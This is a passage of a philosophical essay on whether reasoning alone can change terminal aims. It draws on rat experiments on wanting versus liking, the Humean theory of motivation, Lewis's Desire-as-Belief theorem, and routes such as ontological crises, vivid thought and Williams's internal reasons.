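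### Wanting what was always disgusting

In another experiment, rats changed what they approached without tasting anything again. For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which signalled sugar water. A third lever signalled nothing.

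After at least 50 rounds of training, the experimenters injected twelve rats with drugs that cause a strong appetite for salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the rats saw the levers again but got no salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it within seconds, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Some days later, when the amount of salt in their bodies had returned to normal, the rats were no longer drawn to the salt lever and partly went back to avoiding it.

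These rats had only ever known strong salt as disgusting. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out afresh how attractive a signal is each time the animal meets it. They use a formula in which, leaving aside rewards expected later, the attraction is

r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned from experience and κ depends on its present state. In a familiar state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the attraction is just r. To take invented numbers, if r is −2 for the salt lever and an appetite for salt raises log κ to 5, the attraction becomes 3. It matters that the formula adds the two quantities, because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave it negative.

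It is less clear why these rats adjusted at once when the thirsty ones did not. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier studies, rats with a new appetite for salt also failed to work for it until they had tasted it again. They think their own rats differed because they met a distinctive signal for salt, whereas an animal deciding what to do may rely on its memory of how good the results were. The LessWrong post suggests that timing could matter, since salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, while rats working for food have to press a lever and then walk to a tray. Alternatively, the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, and so learned in a small way that salt is good when one needs it. The post considers this more ordinary explanation less likely but worth checking.

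On Robinson and Berridge's interpretation, something can become attractive without any new evidence that it is good. The rats needed to know that the lever meant salt, but they did not have to discover that salt had become pleasant before the lever attracted them. If people's anger works in a similar way, Anna could wake up after a bad night, see Ben's car outside, and want him punished although she has learned nothing new about him. The wish might be gone by evening, also for no reason. But the experiment did not test whether a belief could have prevented the change, since the rats received no information that counted against approaching the lever.

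### Wanting without liking

If Anna got no satisfaction from seeing Ben humiliated, she might still want it to happen again. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have long argued that wanting a reward and enjoying it depend on different processes in the brain. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they reviewed the evidence, including their own new study of animals with depleted dopamine. They concluded that dopamine systems give a reward "incentive salience", which makes it attractive and motivates the animal to pursue it, but do not produce the pleasure of the reward.

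Normally the emotion and the aim change together, but one can change without the other. Berridge points out that pleasure without incentive salience would be a pleasant state with no object, and would not make anyone want more of the thing that caused it. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, by Berridge and Robinson, explains addiction as an excessive amplification of wanting. Someone with an addiction may be strongly drawn to a drug when she sees a reminder of it, although she enjoys it no more than she used to. Based on the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge suggest that people could even want a drug when they know it will be unpleasant. They are extrapolating, since they tested salt and not drugs, but their suggestion would explain why telling people that a drug is no longer enjoyable so often fails to stop them taking it.

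If someone takes a drug only for pleasure and comes to believe it will give her none, she loses her reason to take it. If she is still drawn to it, her desire no longer responds to reasons in this respect. Her belief can still influence what she does. She can walk home by a different street to avoid the bar, or ask a friend to keep her money.

Even so, wanting something without expecting to enjoy it is not necessarily irrational, as in the case of the mother who dies saving her son. If Anna still pursued revenge after learning that it brings her no relief, she would be making something like the addict's mistake only if relief had been her aim all along.

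The pull that Berridge and Robinson describe also probably doesn't always amount to an aim. The rats nibbled a metal lever even though nibbling had never produced any salt, so they were probably not carrying out a plan to get some. Someone can feel drawn to the bar while her aim is never to drink again. Anna might feel a strong urge to say something cruel when Ben walks in, without wishing to see him ruined.

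### What the rats cannot show about reasons

All these comparisons are limited because no discovery about the past could show that a rat was mistaken to be thirsty. Thirst does not present the world as being any particular way, whereas Anna's anger presents someone as having done wrong, which can turn out to be false. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when an animal learns that the basis of its emotion was false, as Anna did when she read the expert's report.

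It is also hard to tell from these experiments whether an animal has responded to a reason or merely undergone a change. A rat that has tried a drink when it wasn't thirsty will later work less for that drink when it isn't thirsty. It may have learned that the drink is not worth much to a rat that isn't thirsty. Or the taste may simply have lowered the value its brain assigns to the drink, as a blow to the head might. The rat would press the lever the same number of times in either case.

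Suppose Anna sees Ben humiliated at the family dinner, feels sorry for him, and decides that his suffering is not worth wanting. The next day her doctor tells her that her new tablets make people feel sorry for almost anyone. If she treated her pity as evidence that she had been wrong to want revenge, the doctor's news is a higher-order defeater, and she has a conclusion to reconsider. If the dinner merely changed what she wanted, she learns how the change happened but has nothing to reconsider.

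## Why do Humeans say that belief alone cannot give or remove a terminal aim?

Suppose Ben did forge the will and Anna has no false beliefs left about what he did. After seeing him humiliated at the family dinner, she concludes that his suffering is not worth wanting, and she stops wanting it. A belief about worth seems to have removed one of her terminal aims. Philosophers who follow Hume deny that the belief could have done this by itself. They think that either Anna also had some other desire, such as a dislike of cruelty, or her wish ended without any reasoning. They would say the same about a belief that seemed to give her an aim, for instance if she came to think that peace with Ben was worth having and then began to want it.

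Their view, the Humean theory of motivation, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, every action requires a desire as well as a belief. The strong form adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one. Only the strong form conflicts with what seems to have happened to Anna. If a belief gave her a desire to make peace, and that desire led her to telephone Ben, her call still came from a desire and a belief, as the weak form requires.

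### Hume: passions represent nothing

Hume thinks reasoning either works out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or finds out what causes what. Neither moves people unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debts. If Anna didn't care whether Ben lost his job, or about anything that might follow, she would have no interest in learning what losing it would cause. Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action, and infers that it cannot prevent one either. Only an opposite impulse could hold back Anna's wish for revenge, and if reason alone could supply that impulse, it could also move her to act when nothing opposed it. This is why he writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

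This argument depends on Hume's list of what reasoning can discover. Someone who thinks that people can also discover what is worth wanting will say that Hume left out the discovery most likely to motivate them. But Hume has a further argument that would apply to any discovery.

A belief is contrary to reason when it misrepresents the facts, and only something that represents can do that. Hume says a passion is an "original existence" and represents nothing. His anger no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. So no truth can contradict a passion, and no passion is contrary to reason. Hume accepts even that it would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is the lesser of two goods for himself.

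The comparison with height is hard to accept, because a man's height isn't about anything, whereas Anna is angry with Ben about the will. Many philosophers of emotion think that her anger presents him as having wronged her, and so would be mistaken if he hadn't. A follower of Hume might reply that only her judgement represents Ben as having wronged her, and that the anger just accompanies it. But this doesn't fit the woman on the rollercoaster, who is afraid even though she judges that she is safe. If her fear presents the ride as dangerous, that content doesn't come from her judgement.

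Anna's wish for revenge is a desire, however, and it is less clear that desires present their objects as being any particular way. On one view, to want something is to see it as good in some way. Anna's wish would then present Ben's suffering as good, and she could discover that it isn't. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, adapts a possible counterexample from Warren Quinn. A man turns on every radio that he believes is off. He doesn't dislike silence or hope to hear anything; he just wants the radio on. If there could be such a man, a person can want something without seeing any good in it. But his behaviour is baffling in a way that Anna's is not, which suggests that ordinary desires involve more than a tendency to act.

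Even if desires represent nothing, Hume's conclusion doesn't follow as easily as he thinks. Anna's plan to report Ben isn't true or false either. But if she learned that a report would achieve nothing, and stuck to the plan with no other purpose in mind, she would be making a mistake that didn't rest on any false judgement. People sometimes do this, although Hume assumes they never do. He says that once we discover that an action won't bring about what we want, it "must become indifferent" to us. If a belief can make it irrational to keep a plan, even though plans cannot be false, then perhaps a belief can also make it irrational to keep a desire, though Hume's opponents still have to explain how.

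### Smith: direction of fit

In work from 1987 and 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith defended the weak form of the theory without claiming that desires are about nothing. Suppose Anna believes that Ben has lost his job, and also wants him to have lost it. Then she sees him at his desk. Her belief was false, and she should change it to fit the world. Seeing Ben doesn't show that anything was wrong with her desire. If she acts on it, she will try to change the world to fit what she wants. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit".

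Smith's argument, which May discusses, goes roughly like this. Anyone who acts intentionally has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and such a state is a desire. A belief, by contrast, has to fit the world, and no state has both directions of fit. So nobody acts on beliefs alone.

Some philosophers have replied that a single state can have both directions of fit. Others have nicknamed such states "besires". On this view, Anna's conviction that peace with Ben is worth having might also be her desire for peace. But on a bad day, she might keep the conviction and have no wish to speak to him, which is hard to explain if the conviction and the desire are the same state.

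Smith's opponents have a better reply, which is to accept his whole argument but say that a belief might produce a desire without being one. May takes this view, and so, surprisingly, does Smith. According to Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), Smith thinks that people who deliberate about their desires try to make them more coherent and unified. On his view, to believe that something is worth wanting is to believe that one would want it if one were fully rational. Anna might try to reconcile her wish for revenge with everything else she wants and values, find that she can't, and conclude that she wouldn't have this wish if she were fully rational. If she is rational enough, she then loses it. Her reasoning is partly about desires, but none of her actual desires has to be a premise in it. So the argument from direction of fit can show that Anna needs a desire in order to act,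 but not where her desires have to come from.

James Lenman tried to extend Smith's argument to close this gap. He allows that a belief might cause a desire by itself, but denies that this could make sense as reasoning. He compares it to Thomas Nagel's example of someone who learns that there is no parsley on the moon and therefore wants to put some there. May replies that the cases obviously differ, because someone who believes that an action is right sees something in its favor, while the person who wants to put parsley on the moon does not. This seems correct. Anna's friends would understand her if she said that she had given up on revenge because it wasn't worth wanting, even if they disagreed.

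Stephen Finlay, another critic whom May discusses, complains that a desire produced in this way would merely happen to a person, like a reflex. He thinks that someone adopts a new end voluntarily only if a further desire motivates her to adopt it. May answers that Finlay is assuming what he needs to prove. Finlay's complaint would also apply to beliefs formed in response to evidence. When Anna accepted the handwriting expert's report in the earlier version of the story, she was responding to evidence, even though she didn't choose to be convinced and no desire had to motivate her.

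### Sinhababu: no desire out without a desire in

Sinhababu thinks that Smith's version of the Humean theory is too weak, because it would allow reason to be the master of the passions. He adds a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", according to which reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. This applies to losing desires as well as gaining them. He claims only that the principle is true of human beings, and allows that creatures with other kinds of minds may be possible. The principle also allows desires to change without reasoning, for example after a blow to the head. But if he is right, Anna's belief that revenge is not worth wanting could not have led her, through reasoning, to stop wanting it unless she also wanted something else.

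Sinhababu supports the principle by arguing that desires explain both what people do and how they think and feel while deciding. Desires direct attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen will notice the coconut cream pie and not the wood grain of the table. Vivid images also make desires stronger. Sinhababu takes an example from Hume. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians asked Aristides to hear it on their behalf, and he told them only that it was very advantageous and very unjust. They voted against it. Hume thought that this did not prove how much they loved justice, because nobody can form a vivid picture of "advantage". If they had been able to imagine the burning ships, they might have voted the other way.

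Sinhababu uses these ideas to explain why acting from duty feels so different from doing what one wants. Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, and his friends invite him to a party. If he stays in to mark the papers, he may say he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu thinks the teacher has an aversion to breaking his promise, even though it sounds as if a belief about duty has defeated a desire. The aversion would explain why the thought of breaking the promise makes him anxious, while the thought of missing the party only disappoints him. It can be strong without feeling intense, because obligation, like advantage, is hard to picture. If he imagines the students' faces, he will feel it more. Everyone has to accept that aversions exist, since nothing else so easily explains why a person surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves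 away. Sinhababu therefore sees no need for another kind of motive that comes from belief alone.

He could explain Anna's change of heart in the same way. She had always disliked cruelty, but for a year she pictured the forged will rather than what she was trying to do to Ben. At dinner she saw it in front of her, and her dislike became stronger than her wish for revenge.

### Roberta and the textile workers

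The best-known case against this view comes from Stephen Darwall. In his example, Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university, she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, many of whom have lung disease and low wages, and whose employers have used violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets in support of a boycott. Darwall thinks her vivid awareness of the workers' situation gave her a new desire, and that this didn't require an earlier desire to relieve suffering.

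Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire. If she already wanted people not to suffer, she would naturally be dismayed to learn from the film that they suffer more than she had thought.

Darwall says it would be strange to describe Roberta as seeing the film as an opportunity to satisfy a desire she already had. Sinhababu agrees, but thinks this description gets her desire wrong. In his view, she wants people not to suffer, and she would be just as glad if someone else helped them. Darwall also asks why, if she had such a desire, she had never tried to find out who was suffering. Sinhababu replies that she had a reassuring picture of the world. He likewise strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but rarely thinks about it because he believes she is safe.

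He also imagines a man called Pinkerton who sees the same film and understands it just as well. Pinkerton has a sadistic streak and dislikes working-class people who stand up for themselves, so he looks for a summer job as an anti-union thug. This shows that vivid awareness of suffering doesn't lead everyone to want to relieve it. It doesn't show that a belief about what one ought to do is equally powerless, since Pinkerton presumably doesn't believe he ought to help the workers. If he did believe it and still threatened them, Darwall's side could say he was being irrational.

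May therefore changes the example. In his version, Roberta comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and this belief plays a part in causing her to do so. A desire that people not suffer no longer gives the belief a role, so he thinks that Humeans will have to suppose that she also wanted to do whatever is right. They would then explain her action like this:

desire to do whatever is right + belief that helping is right → desire to help, as a means

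May's own explanation is shorter:

belief that helping is right → desire to help, for its own sake

May holds that Roberta ends up with a new terminal aim, while Humeans hold that she has always had the terminal aim of doing what is right, and that helping the workers is a way of achieving it. May thinks the Humean account distorts how people change. Smith made a similar point about a man who reads Peter Singer and becomes a utilitarian, so that he helps strangers as much as his own family. Later he changes his mind and puts his family first again. It would be odd if all he had ever wanted for its own sake was to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

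May also points out how often people explain actions by beliefs about what is right. In 2010, Florida governor Charlie Crist proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison for alleged lewd behaviour on stage, and said he had decided to do it because he thought it was the right thing to do. May reports that Google searches returned more than 35 million results for phrases such as "because it was the right thing to do", but only about 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". He argues that Humeans have to treat the more common explanations as mistaken or incomplete, so the burden of proof is on them.

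This evidence is weak because people often leave things out of explanations. If Anna says that she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, nobody concludes that she had no desire to stay dry. She doesn't mention the desire because everyone takes it for granted. Crist may likewise have left out a desire to do what is right, since people expect politicians to have one.

May has a stronger argument about where the supposed desire comes from. If every desire that makes sense of an action had to come from an earlier one, Roberta's desire to do what is right would need another desire behind it, and so on. Humeans stop the regress by allowing that some desires simply arise, perhaps from upbringing, and can then make sense of what a person does. May asks why the desire to help the workers could not simply arise from her belief. He accepts that she must be disposed to want what she believes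 is right, but says this disposition is not a desire. He compares it with ordinary inference. People who believe that it is raining and that the street gets wet when it rains can conclude that the street is wet without also having a belief about which forms of argument are valid.

### Is the Humean explanation simpler?

Sinhababu's main answer is that his theory is simpler. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and that reasoning neither creates nor removes them. If desires like these can explain all the other cases too, he sees no reason to add a process by which beliefs alone create desires. He admits the mind is complicated, but thinks theories of it should be no more complicated than the evidence requires.

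May doubts that simplicity is a good guide to the mind. Psychologists used to speak of memory in general, but now distinguish short-term from long-term memory, and memory for facts from memory for skills. He also denies that his theory is much more complicated than Sinhababu's. Both theories include beliefs, desires and transitions from one to the other. The only difference is that May allows some of these transitions to happen without an earlier desire. He adds that simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only when the two are otherwise equally good.

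This last point is the most important, because it is hard to tell whether the explanations are equally good. Suppose Anna had long felt uneasy whenever she pictured Ben in tears. Her unease would be good evidence that she already disliked cruelty, and the Humean explanation of her change of heart would be very natural. But suppose she had never felt such unease, and gave up revenge after calmly thinking through an argument. Sinhababu could still say that she had wanted all along to do what is right, and that this desire was too abstract to cause much feeling. He may be right, but if she could have had the desire with or without the unease, her feelings are weak evidence of whether she had it.

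Simplicity gives Sinhababu's view some support. People often change their minds about what to do because of desires they already have, and it is sensible to look for such a desire before supposing that there was none. But this is only a reason to expect a desire in most cases, while his principle requires one in every case.

### Lewis: wanting is not believing good

A stronger claim than May's is that a rational person always wants something exactly as strongly as she believes that it is good. If so, Anna's wish for revenge would have to disappear when she became certain that revenge was not good, and she would need no other desire to get rid of it. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis argued that this claim cannot be true, in order to defend the Humean view "against one sort of opponent". He gave a simpler version of his argument in 1996.

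Lewis used a measure of desirability from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain how it works. Let C(A) be how confident a person is that A is true, from 0 to 1, and let C(E | A) be how confident she is of E on the supposition that A is true. Let V(A) be how desirable she finds A. Now divide the ways in which A could come true into alternatives E, exactly one of which must hold. Then

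V(A) = Σ V(A and E) × C(E | A).

So the desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Anna gives a value of 1 to Ben's losing his job and minding, and 0 to his losing it and being glad. If she is 90 per cent confident that he would mind, his losing it has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she hears that he hates the job and her confidence drops to 10 per cent, the desirability drops to 0.1. Humeans do not object to this, because her beliefs affect how much she wants him to lose his job only through the values she already gives to the two more specific outcomes.

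Now let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the claim that A is good. To keep things simple, Lewis ignores degrees of goodness, and V runs from 0 to 1. His opponent claims that for every A, and whatever a rational person's credences happen to be,

V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis calls this claim "Desire as Belief". He then asks what happens if the person learns that A is true. By Jeffrey's formula, this shouldn't change how desirable A is. She already worked out V(A) on the supposition that A was true, so finding out that it really is true makes no difference. But after learning A, her confidence in A° becomes C(A° | A), and Desire as Belief has to hold for her new credences too. So V(A) must equal C(A° | A) as well as C(A°), which means that

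C(A° | A) = C(A°).

A and A° have to be independent, so learning that A has happened must never make her more or less confident that A is good. This has to remain true whatever else she learns, but some things she could learn would make it false.

Let A be the claim that Ben is suffering and A° the claim that his suffering is good. Suppose Anna gives each claim a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 1/4. She then talks to an aunt who knows how Ben is and whose moral judgement she trusts completely. The aunt tells her only that either Ben is suffering or it would be good if he were. This rules out the combination in which both claims are false and leaves the other three equally likely.

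| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is suffering, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben is suffering, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben is not suffering, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben is not suffering, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| C(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anna is now more confident that Ben's suffering would be good, because this is true in two of the three remaining combinations. But if she supposes that he is suffering, only the top two rows matter, and her aunt has told her nothing that favours one over the other. C(A° | A) is therefore (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2, as before. Desire as Belief would require the strength of Anna's desire for Ben to suffer to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

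Her aunt could have caused the same problem with a less peculiar remark, such as that if Ben is suffering, it is not good. This rules out the top row instead, so C(A°) falls to 1/3 and C(A° | A) falls to 0. Lewis concluded that, apart from trivial cases, nobody can satisfy Desire as Belief and also learn from evidence in the normal way. He thought it was much more reasonable to give up Desire as Belief.

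### Replies to the theorem

Huw Price replied in 1989 that Lewis's opponent had simply chosen the wrong formula. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Price suggested

V(A) = C(A° | A).

On this proposal, Anna wants Ben to suffer to the extent that she thinks his suffering would be good, supposing it happened. After her aunt's first remark, that extent is still 1/2, so the contradiction disappears. The formula is also more natural than the original, since people who wonder whether to want something normally ask what it would be like if they got it.

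Lewis argued that Price's formula amounted to saying that people want A to the extent that they expect something objectively good to happen if A does. Rational people with the same beliefs would then all have to want the same things. He called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He did not claim that the formula was inconsistent. As Campbell points out, he did not try to refute this form of anti-Humeanism either, presumably because he found it too implausible to worry about. But someone who thinks there are truths about what is worth wanting, and that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about those truths, would be happy to accept it.

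Campbell adds that people might have different standards of what counts as good, so two people with the same beliefs could still want different things. This makes the view easier to accept, but a Humean could ask where Anna's standard comes from. If she has it only because of what she cares about, her aims still depend on her desires.

Campbell also thinks that Lewis's proof is unsound. He argues that if Desire as Belief is true, C(A°) is already a conditional credence: her confidence that a good state of affairs will obtain if A comes true. Learning A would not change it, so the table above misrepresents her state of mind. But Lewis had argued in earlier work that no proposition could have a probability that always matched a conditional one in this way. Campbell replies that philosophers still dispute this earlier result, but it is awkward for a defence of Desire as Belief to depend on the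 result being wrong.

Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by appealing to the meaning of "good". Lewis assumes that A° remains the same proposition when Anna's credences change. But perhaps "Ben's suffering is good", when Anna says it, means something like "I approve of his suffering". The proposition she has to believe could then change with her state of mind, so that the two sides of the equation stay equal. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any number between 0 and 1, one can find some proposition that Anna believes to that degree, but it need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply can be easy and still succeed, and that serious theories of ethics do make claims about goodness depend on the speaker's state of mind.

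Anna concluded that revenge isn't worth wanting, and she disapproves of it for that reason. Her conclusion doesn't seem to be that she disapproves of revenge, as their suggestion would require. If her belief were only about her own attitude, she could use it to report that her aim had changed, but it could hardly explain why she ought to change it. Hájek and Pettit's example of the word "right" is more promising. On some theories, the right action is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own beliefs. What is right for Anna then depends on what she believes, although what is good does not. But this helps most with beliefs about what to do, and her question was about what to want.

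Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that the evidence in Lewis's examples mixes facts with values. They suggest keeping the two independent, so that the probability of each complete possibility is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its values. If Anna learns only facts, her beliefs about what is good will then stay the same. A and A° will remain independent, and Desire as Belief will cause no contradiction for purely factual claims such as "Ben is suffering". She gets into difficulty only when she learns a mixed claim such as "Ben is suffering or it would be good if he were".

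In real life, however, facts and values are often mixed. At the dinner, Anna saw what Ben's suffering was like and became less confident that it was good. Lewis's proof also assumes that learning A will leave the desirability of A unchanged. Bradley and List reply that we should no longer expect this when the facts bear on what is good, and they conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

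Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reject that assumption, which they call Invariance, and keep Jeffrey's theory. In an online discussion, Wolfgang Schwarz derives it from Jeffrey's own account, in which the desirability of A given B is the desirability of "A and B". Since "A and A" is just A, the desirability of A given A is the desirability of A. Orri Stefánsson argues in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) that Invariance is false, and Bradley and Stefánsson claim in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) that it is inconsistent with the standard version of Jeffrey's theory. Their argument relies on how Jeffrey treats tautologies. If desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, a tautology should always score zero, because it is never news. Once Anna is certain that Ben is suffering, this is no longer news to her either, so it should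 score zero too. But it isn't obvious that she wants it any less, because she may only be measuring from a different starting point.

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek suggested other ways to resist Lewis's argument. An opponent of Hume could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would bring about, or say that Lewis has refuted only a claim about impossibly perfect reasoners. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* strengthens Lewis's case with a further argument against the thesis, though Bradley and Stefánsson say that this argument also relies on Invariance.

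### What the theorem leaves open

Lewis's simple version of the thesis was never very plausible, because it fails to distinguish how good something is from how sure a person is that it is good. Suppose Anna is certain that an apology from Ben would be good, but only slightly, with a value of 0.1. She thinks being friends again is equally likely to be wonderful, with a value of 1, or worth nothing. If her desires matched her confidence that each thing was good, she would want the apology to degree 1 and the friendship only to degree 0.5. It would be more sensible to want each in proportion to its expected goodness, which is 0.1 for the apology and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the friendship.

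In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this alternative. He says that it is consistent with decision theory and that neither side needs Desire as Belief. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the contents of claims about value are not fixed. So Lewis has shown at most that one very simple formula does not describe the connection between a rational person's desires and her beliefs about what is good, not that the two are independent.

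Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that Desire as Belief would not refute Hume even if it were true, because it is a claim about what rationality requires, not about what desires are or what moves people. Smith wrote in 1987 that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. A Humean could even suppose that rational people meet this requirement by having a general desire for whatever is good.

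Lewis's result, if correct, is equally awkward for people who don't believe in objective values. They could read A° as the claim that A would satisfy Anna's own considered desires. The same proof would then show that she could not always want things to the degree that she believed they would satisfy her. Few people would conclude that learning what would satisfy her gives her no reason to change what she wants. It would be just as hasty to conclude from Lewis's result that she had no reason to give up revenge when she came to believe that it was not worth wanting.

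## By what routes might reasons revise a terminal aim?

Even if Lewis's theorem is compatible with Anna having a reason against revenge, someone who believes in such reasons still has to explain how one of them could end her wish. Philosophers have proposed at least six ways reasoning might change what a person wants for its own sake. Hume could easily have accepted some of them, but others conflict with his main claims about reason.

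Hume's followers should in any case accept slightly more than he did. He thought that we can criticise a desire only by criticising a belief behind it. *Reason and Desire* (Smith, 1988) explains why this is too simple, using the example of a man who wants to buy a Picasso. If he doesn't realise that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, his failure to want it comes from a gap in his beliefs, as Hume would say. But if he knows it is a Picasso and still has no wish to buy it, none of his beliefs is false and he draws all the right conclusions from them. His mistake is in what he wants, so at least one standard applies to desires but not to beliefs.

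Even this standard needs qualifying. Smith wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he isn't irrational for having no wish to kill her. What people ought to want as a means depends on everything else they want. A Humean can accept this, because it implies nothing about what people ought to want as an end.

### When the thing wanted does not exist

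Clare enters a convent because she wants to serve God for his own sake, not to gain peace of mind or a place in heaven. Twenty years later she stops believing in God. This change in belief ends a terminal aim, since nobody can set about serving someone she thinks does not exist. Hume would not object, because her devotion rested on the belief that God exists.

But Clare has learned nothing that counts against serving God. She may still wish there were a God to serve, and if her faith came back, she would probably resume her old life without feeling that she had changed her mind about its value. One could even say that all she ever wanted was to serve God if there was one, and that she still wants this. On that description, her new belief has not revised her terminal aim.

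An aim can also lose its object more gradually, when a person's picture of the world changes so much that it no longer contains the things she cared about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses artificial agents with this problem. One agent, which has learned classical physics, aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If its designers then give it quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states of the world would fulfil its aim.

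His solution is to translate the old aim into the new picture. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its aim is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. A computer program searches for a way of matching the new positions with the old ones, so that each model of the corridor predicts as nearly as possible what the other predicts about the agent's movements and what it will see. Let U(o) be the value of an old position o, and let P(o | n) be the probability with which the program matches the new position n to o. The value of the new position is then

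U(n) = Σ P(o | n) × U(o).

The best match that de Blanc found pairs the old ends with the new ends and divides the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other position gets 0, which seems correct. The result would be less satisfying if the agent had aimed to stand in the second position from the left. The same calculation would give the new second position 1 and the middle one about 0.5, although nothing in the original aim corresponded to half a success.

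People have crises of this kind too, as de Blanc notes. A man who has spent years defending the honour of his ancestors might learn from a genetic test that his grandfather was adopted. He then has to decide whether he cared about his bloodline or about the people who raised his grandfather, and the test result doesn't settle that. A Humean would expect his other desires to settle it. The translation method would not give him a reason for or against his old aim either, because it only preserves as much of that aim as possible. It would help Clare even less. If she served whatever most resembled God in her new picture of the world, she might end up devoted to the Church or the universe, neither of which she ever loved in that way.

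### Thinking vividly about the facts

A person may know all the relevant facts and rarely think about them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt suggested that such a person should bring the facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could make a difference. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy". It involves no praise or blame, and no appeal to anyone's values. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive the process.

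A man might want above all to be a barrister because his parents spoke of most other jobs with contempt. He knows that they knew very little about other jobs, and that his friends who became nurses and gardeners are happy. If he thinks about this whenever he feels drawn to the law, he may gradually stop associating other work with disgrace. Brandt explained such changes by psychologists' research on conditioning. On his account, the man's desire would fade roughly as a fear of a picture fades when the picture no longer comes with a shock.

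However, attention to true facts can also destroy desires that nobody would call irrational. A husband who pictured his wife's skull every time he wanted to kiss her might soon stop wanting to. And a compulsion might survive any amount of vivid thought, in which case Brandt's definition implies that it is rational. So we need a further explanation of why the changes this process makes to our desires are improvements.

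Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, can explain the barrister's change of heart without supposing that the facts gave him a new desire. He thinks that vivid images strengthen all the effects of a desire, so the man may always have wanted enjoyable work and only now feels how much. Sinhababu's own aversion to being naked in public shows how easy it is to overlook a desire. It moves him to dress in the morning without his feeling it, yet he does feel it when he vividly imagines being naked in public, though he has no need to act. Someone could apparently have an aversion like this for years without noticing it.

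Bernard Williams gave imagination a larger role. In "Internal and External Reasons", he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from motivations she already has. These include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as ordinary desires. Deliberation can involve much more than finding means. By imagining what it would be like to get something, a person may stop wanting it, or start wanting something else.

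The route has to begin with something the person already cares about. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he join the army because the men of the family always have. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing else he cares about would lead him to enlist, Williams denies that he has any reason to, however much his family appeal to tradition.

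One might ask why the desires a person would have after careful deliberation matter more than the ones she has. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that many writers identify a person's real interests with what she would prefer if she reflected rationally, with full information, enough time and no pressure. But caring about those conditions is already a preference about one's preferences, and not everybody has it. Some people feel that they discover what they really want when they are excited or deeply moved. An impulsive man could reasonably ask why he should defer to a calmer person he doesn't want to become.

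### Deciding what a vague aim amounts to

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what is "towards" our ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). David Wiggins thought that Aristotle had been misunderstood, because what is "towards" an end includes its parts as well as the means to it.

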